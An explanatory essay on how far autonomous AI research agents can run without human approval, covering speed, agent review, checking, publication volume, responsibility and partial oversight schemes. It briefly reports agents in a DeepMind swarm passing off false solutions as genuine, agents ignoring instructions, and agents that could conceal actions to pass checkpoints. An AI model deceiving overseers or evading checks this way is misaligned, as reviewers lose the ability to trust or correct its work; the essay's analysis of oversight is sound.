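An agent can work through nights and weekends, but the person who approves its steps usually doesn't. If each step takes two hours, an agent running without a pause completes 84 steps a week. It completes only 25 if someone who works from nine to five on weekdays has to approve each step before the next one starts, even if that person always answers immediately. Ten agents running in parallel would send that person 250 requests a week, and at ten minutes per request, the approver would have no time for anything else.

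Delay also leaves problems unsolved for longer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist whose team took most of a decade to work out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before the team had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google agent that generates hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first.

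In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to 1.4 million deaths from cirrhosis a year. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his had any benefit, but two of Co-Scientist's did. If a treatment prevented only 1% of those deaths, having it a year earlier would save 14,000 lives.

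Both examples come from the company that built the system, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis in two days, but the years Penadés's team spent also went into proving theirs. In the liver study, if two of the five drugs work, picking three at random would include both 30% of the time. Google DeepMind itself says that the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most fields, and removing human approval wouldn't speed up lab work such as growing cells.

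The argument from speed is therefore strongest where a computer can do the testing. AlphaEvolve, another Google system, runs unattended because a program scores every algorithm it proposes. Gusev and Bernal Neira go further and recommend running agents over whole fields and publishing the results. They would start with subjects such as pure mathematics, optimisation theory and quantum algorithms, where machines can check results and a correct result is unlikely to hurt anyone. Other agents would look for errors as the results appeared, and whoever paid for the run would also pay for the checking.

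Gusev and Bernal Neira say that the human was the slowest component in their runs. Since they read the output only afterwards, they don't think their presence made the runs safer. They also argue that if researchers in a field hold back, others will do the work instead, because anyone with access to the models can. This argument is less convincing for the largest runs, which few organisations can afford, and they list access to very large computations as a point where restrictions could work.

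They want other changes to accompany the handover of research to machines. In their view, institutions should stop judging researchers by how many papers they publish. Journals should label each claim according to whether a machine, other agents or a person has checked it. Fields should also train more people, because somebody has to understand the work well enough to audit it and choose its direction.

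Some critics reply that science doesn't need more speed. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites an estimate that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. If AI made everything else instantaneous, a scientist would get through only about 2.2 times as much work. That limit doesn't apply to an agent working alone, although the people who fund and test its ideas still have paperwork. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University, writing in Newsday, points out that people already know enough about climate change to act on it. This is a fair reply to claims that autonomous research will solve climate change, but some patients still need drugs that nobody has found.

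### Whether machines can do the checking

Proof assistants and reruns of computations can check some results without human judgment. For most other results, an unattended process has to rely on agents reviewing each other's work. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this lowers the quality of review less than one might expect. According to research they cite, human reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters deliberately insert into papers and agree with one another only weakly. Agents can also rerun every calculation in a paper, which human reviewers rarely have time to do.

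The main weakness of agent reviewers is that they tend to miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors, two independent reviewers would both miss about one error in six, while nine would all miss only about one in 3,800. Using models from different developers reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

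They propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. If the experts checked 300 claims and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%. A sample of 300 would be enough for this even if the agents had produced a million claims.

A sample is much less useful for finding one dangerous result. If only one of 100,000 results were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

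### How much checking scientists do now

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI, and they put most of that time into more research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

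Gusev and Bernal Neira also report from the survey that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the researchers who collected them work for Google, which sells AI. The survey supports the claim that work is shifting from producing results to checking them. It does not measure how many errors the checking finds, and it covers people who use AI in their daily work, not agents that run alone for a week.

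Self-reported savings can also mislead because a person who skips the checking appears to save more time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the time on the clock with the total cost of a piece of work, including the errors that somebody has to deal with later. In Lijo's model, a worker who trusts an AI system *m* times too much loses

*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With *κ* = 10 and *m* = 5, the worker saves about 16 minutes of checking but causes errors that cost 40 minutes, a net loss of 24. The model also implies that better AI reduces the need for checking only gradually. Halving the error rate shortens the ideal check by a fixed amount, about seven minutes in this example, until checking is no longer worthwhile at all.

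Usage records give a different view from surveys. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers without using ChatGPT.

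The study also reports that 98% of scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that this question went to 250 people, who had to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their forecasts don't show that discovery has already sped up.

Checking seems especially likely to suffer under time pressure. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams whose AI assistants produced material faster than the teams could discuss it. Two of the teams independently wrote that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". The sprint included no comparison teams with more time or no AI, so the deadline may have contributed as much to the lack of vetting as the assistants did.

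### More papers, fewer topics

The backlog also affects the places where scientists share their work. arXiv is a website where researchers, especially in physics, mathematics and computing, post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators decide whether each one is suitable. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of papers submitted in three Septembers:

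| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in the latest month. From 1 October 2026, it limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out rules for authors who use AI. This is good evidence that a system built around human moderators is struggling with the volume. The totals don't measure quality, because they don't show how many papers AI helped to write or how many are wrong.

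Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much volunteers can read. The limit also counts only the person who submits a paper, so a group producing junk can take turns submitting, while a laboratory with three finished papers has to wait. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council says that a fairly small share of authors takes up much of the moderators' time, and Avasthi thinks the remedy should target them. Avasthi would rather have software check whether a paper's statistics match its data, and would give faster treatment to authors who attach their data, code and a record of what the AI did.

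Scientists can publish more papers without widening the range of research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this by using a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI. They checked the model's accuracy against experts' labels. Physics World reports that they applied it to 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six sciences, including physics, biology and medicine.

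Bisht and colleagues cite this study to show that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrinks by 4.63%. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* reports that AI users also received nearly five times as many citations and became research leaders almost a year and a half earlier. A method can therefore help each scientist's career while narrowing the focus of science as a whole.

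The study can't establish how much of the difference AI caused, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools earlier and would probably have published more anyway. Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, notes that the study also counts every kind of AI back to early machine learning, and people chose the questions in nearly all of that research. Agents that choose their own problems might concentrate even more on the same topics, or people might use them to explore subjects that nobody has time for.

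### Who answers for a mistake

One objection to full autonomy is that no person may be clearly responsible if an agent's error or invention harms someone. This objection would remain even if the systems were usually right. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay that warns of this "responsibility gap". Suppose an agent misreads the results of a medical study overnight and doctors act on its paper. The scientist who started the run never saw the analysis, and the company that built the model did not choose the task.

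The essay suggests that institutions create jobs such as AI-validation specialist and consider strict limits on automating certain decisions, including who gets funding and which papers to publish. Validation would take many specialists, since the Purdue backlog alone would occupy one person for more than seven months.

Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that a person or institution must remain responsible for acting on a result, but they argue that someone who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". If people's careers depended on how much they reviewed, they would be tempted to approve work without reading it.

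This is a strong argument against naming someone responsible at the end of the process, but a weaker one against doing so at the start. A person who knows they will answer for a run has good reason to set tighter limits before it begins, provided they also have the authority to stop it.

### Whether people can still follow the work

A second group of critics worries about how automation will affect human understanding. In *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'*, Dashun Wang argues for platforms that preserve creativity, responsibility and surprise, with scientists as the pilots, rather than making complete automation the central goal.

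Le Cong, a biomedical researcher at Stanford University, argues in an interview with GEN that people should set an AI system's objectives and limits and interpret its results, but don't have to direct each step. Cong compares scientific AI to self-driving cars, which crash less often per mile than human drivers. The comparison favours autonomy more than it should, because a wrong scientific conclusion, unlike a crash, can go unnoticed for years.

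Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, describe a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out in 1983. When machines take over routine work, people are left to deal with rare and serious failures but no longer get the practice they need to do so. A young scientist who has only worked with robots may not learn to notice when an instrument is behaving oddly. Keeping a person in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee useful supervision.

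Leonel da Silva and colleagues wrote an opinion article with no new data, and their main example is the A-Lab. Outside chemists found the problems there after publication, so the episode is better evidence for independent expert review than for having somebody approve each step. The article also proposes that researchers register their models, training data and validation methods before starting a high-stakes project, much as doctors register clinical trials. This would make it harder to change the standard of success after seeing the results.

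Some evidence supports the worry about skills. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to a language model did better on exercises, but did worse than other students once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, though it didn't make students better at working alone. But in the board game Go, the quality and originality of human moves improved after programs surpassed the best players. Neither example involves scientists, but both suggest that the effect depends on how people use the machine.

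Those who favour long runs answer that people can keep their skills without approving every step. Google DeepMind suggests that graduate training may need to include periods of work without agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish keeping up with the work from controlling it. For example, nobody can follow everything a chess program calculates, but people still decide what to use it for.

Hosseini would have people do the science and AI check it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. This is attractive because AI reviewers are good at finding faults, but it gives up most of the speed gained by having AI do the research. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that scientists who avoid agents will have to compete for jobs with people who publish far more. That is a reason to expect the idea to fail under current incentives, but not to expect it to produce worse science.

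### Arrangements between full supervision and none

Supervision doesn't have to mean approving every step. Several partial arrangements exist, and each deals with a different risk:

| Arrangement | Risk it addresses | Risk it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the question | A trivial or openly dangerous goal | A harmless question with a dangerous answer; broken rules along the way |
| Limits on budget and running time | Runaway costs; days spent on a dead end | Harm that takes only minutes or hours |
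| Scheduled checkpoints | Early mistakes that spoil later work | Irreversible actions between checkpoints; anything the agent hides |
| Approval for actions outside the plan | Unexpected experiments, purchases or use of a network | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| An isolated environment | Damage to other people's systems | Wrong results; dangerous information in the final report |
| Independent checking of the final output | Errors, false claims and reward hacking | Harm during the run |

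Time limits are easy to impose, but dangerous work can be quick. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known nerve agents. Agents in the DeepMind swarm needed only 27 minutes to pass off false solutions to all the remaining problems as genuine.

Requiring approval only for actions outside the protocol saves people a lot of time. Cong recommends telling an agent that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." If one step in 20 fell outside the protocol, the ten agents in the earlier example would send at most 42 requests a week, which would take seven hours to answer instead of a whole working week. But an agent can ignore an instruction, as some did in the DeepMind swarm. Software that blocks any action not on a list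 would be safer, although someone would still have to write a good list.

More frequent checkpoints reduce wasted work but slow the run. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once every 50 hours on average, and everything it does afterwards is worthless until somebody notices. Each review pauses the run for an hour and always finds the mistake.

| Time between reviews | Share of total time that produces usable work |
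|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 82% |
| 100 hours | 43% |

The best interval is roughly √(2*cm*), where *c* is the length of the pause and *m* is the average time between mistakes. Here that gives √(2 × 1 × 50), or 10 hours. If the agent has to wait 16 hours because the reviewer has gone home, the best interval rises to 40 hours and only about half the time is productive. Supervisors can therefore speed up the work considerably by answering quickly, and still review it.

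This calculation covers only honest mistakes that a reviewer can recognise. An agent that conceals what it has done could pass every checkpoint. Monitoring between checkpoints might help, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A separate system could also check each action before the agent takes it, as Bengio and colleagues propose for their Scientist AI.

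Independent checking at the end works only if the system leaves enough evidence. Ding and colleagues looked at a sample of 24 systems and found a reported method for checking that results were new in only 38% of them. The agent must also be unable to edit the record, as with the ledger in Autonomous Science Bench. Checking that a result is correct doesn't show whether it is safe to publish, so Gusev and Bernal Neira want a separate decision about release in fields where a correct result could do harm.

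They would set the level of supervision based on how much damage a result could do and whether anyone could undo it. A run that searches for proofs inside an isolated computer may need little more than a check of the final theorem. A run that orders biological materials needs someone to approve the orders before they are sent.

They also want fields to decide in advance what evidence would justify less supervision. For example, a field might agree that if audits showed agents reviewed a certain kind of result as reliably as experts, it would accept such results without a human reading them. If a later audit found more errors, people would have to start reading them again.
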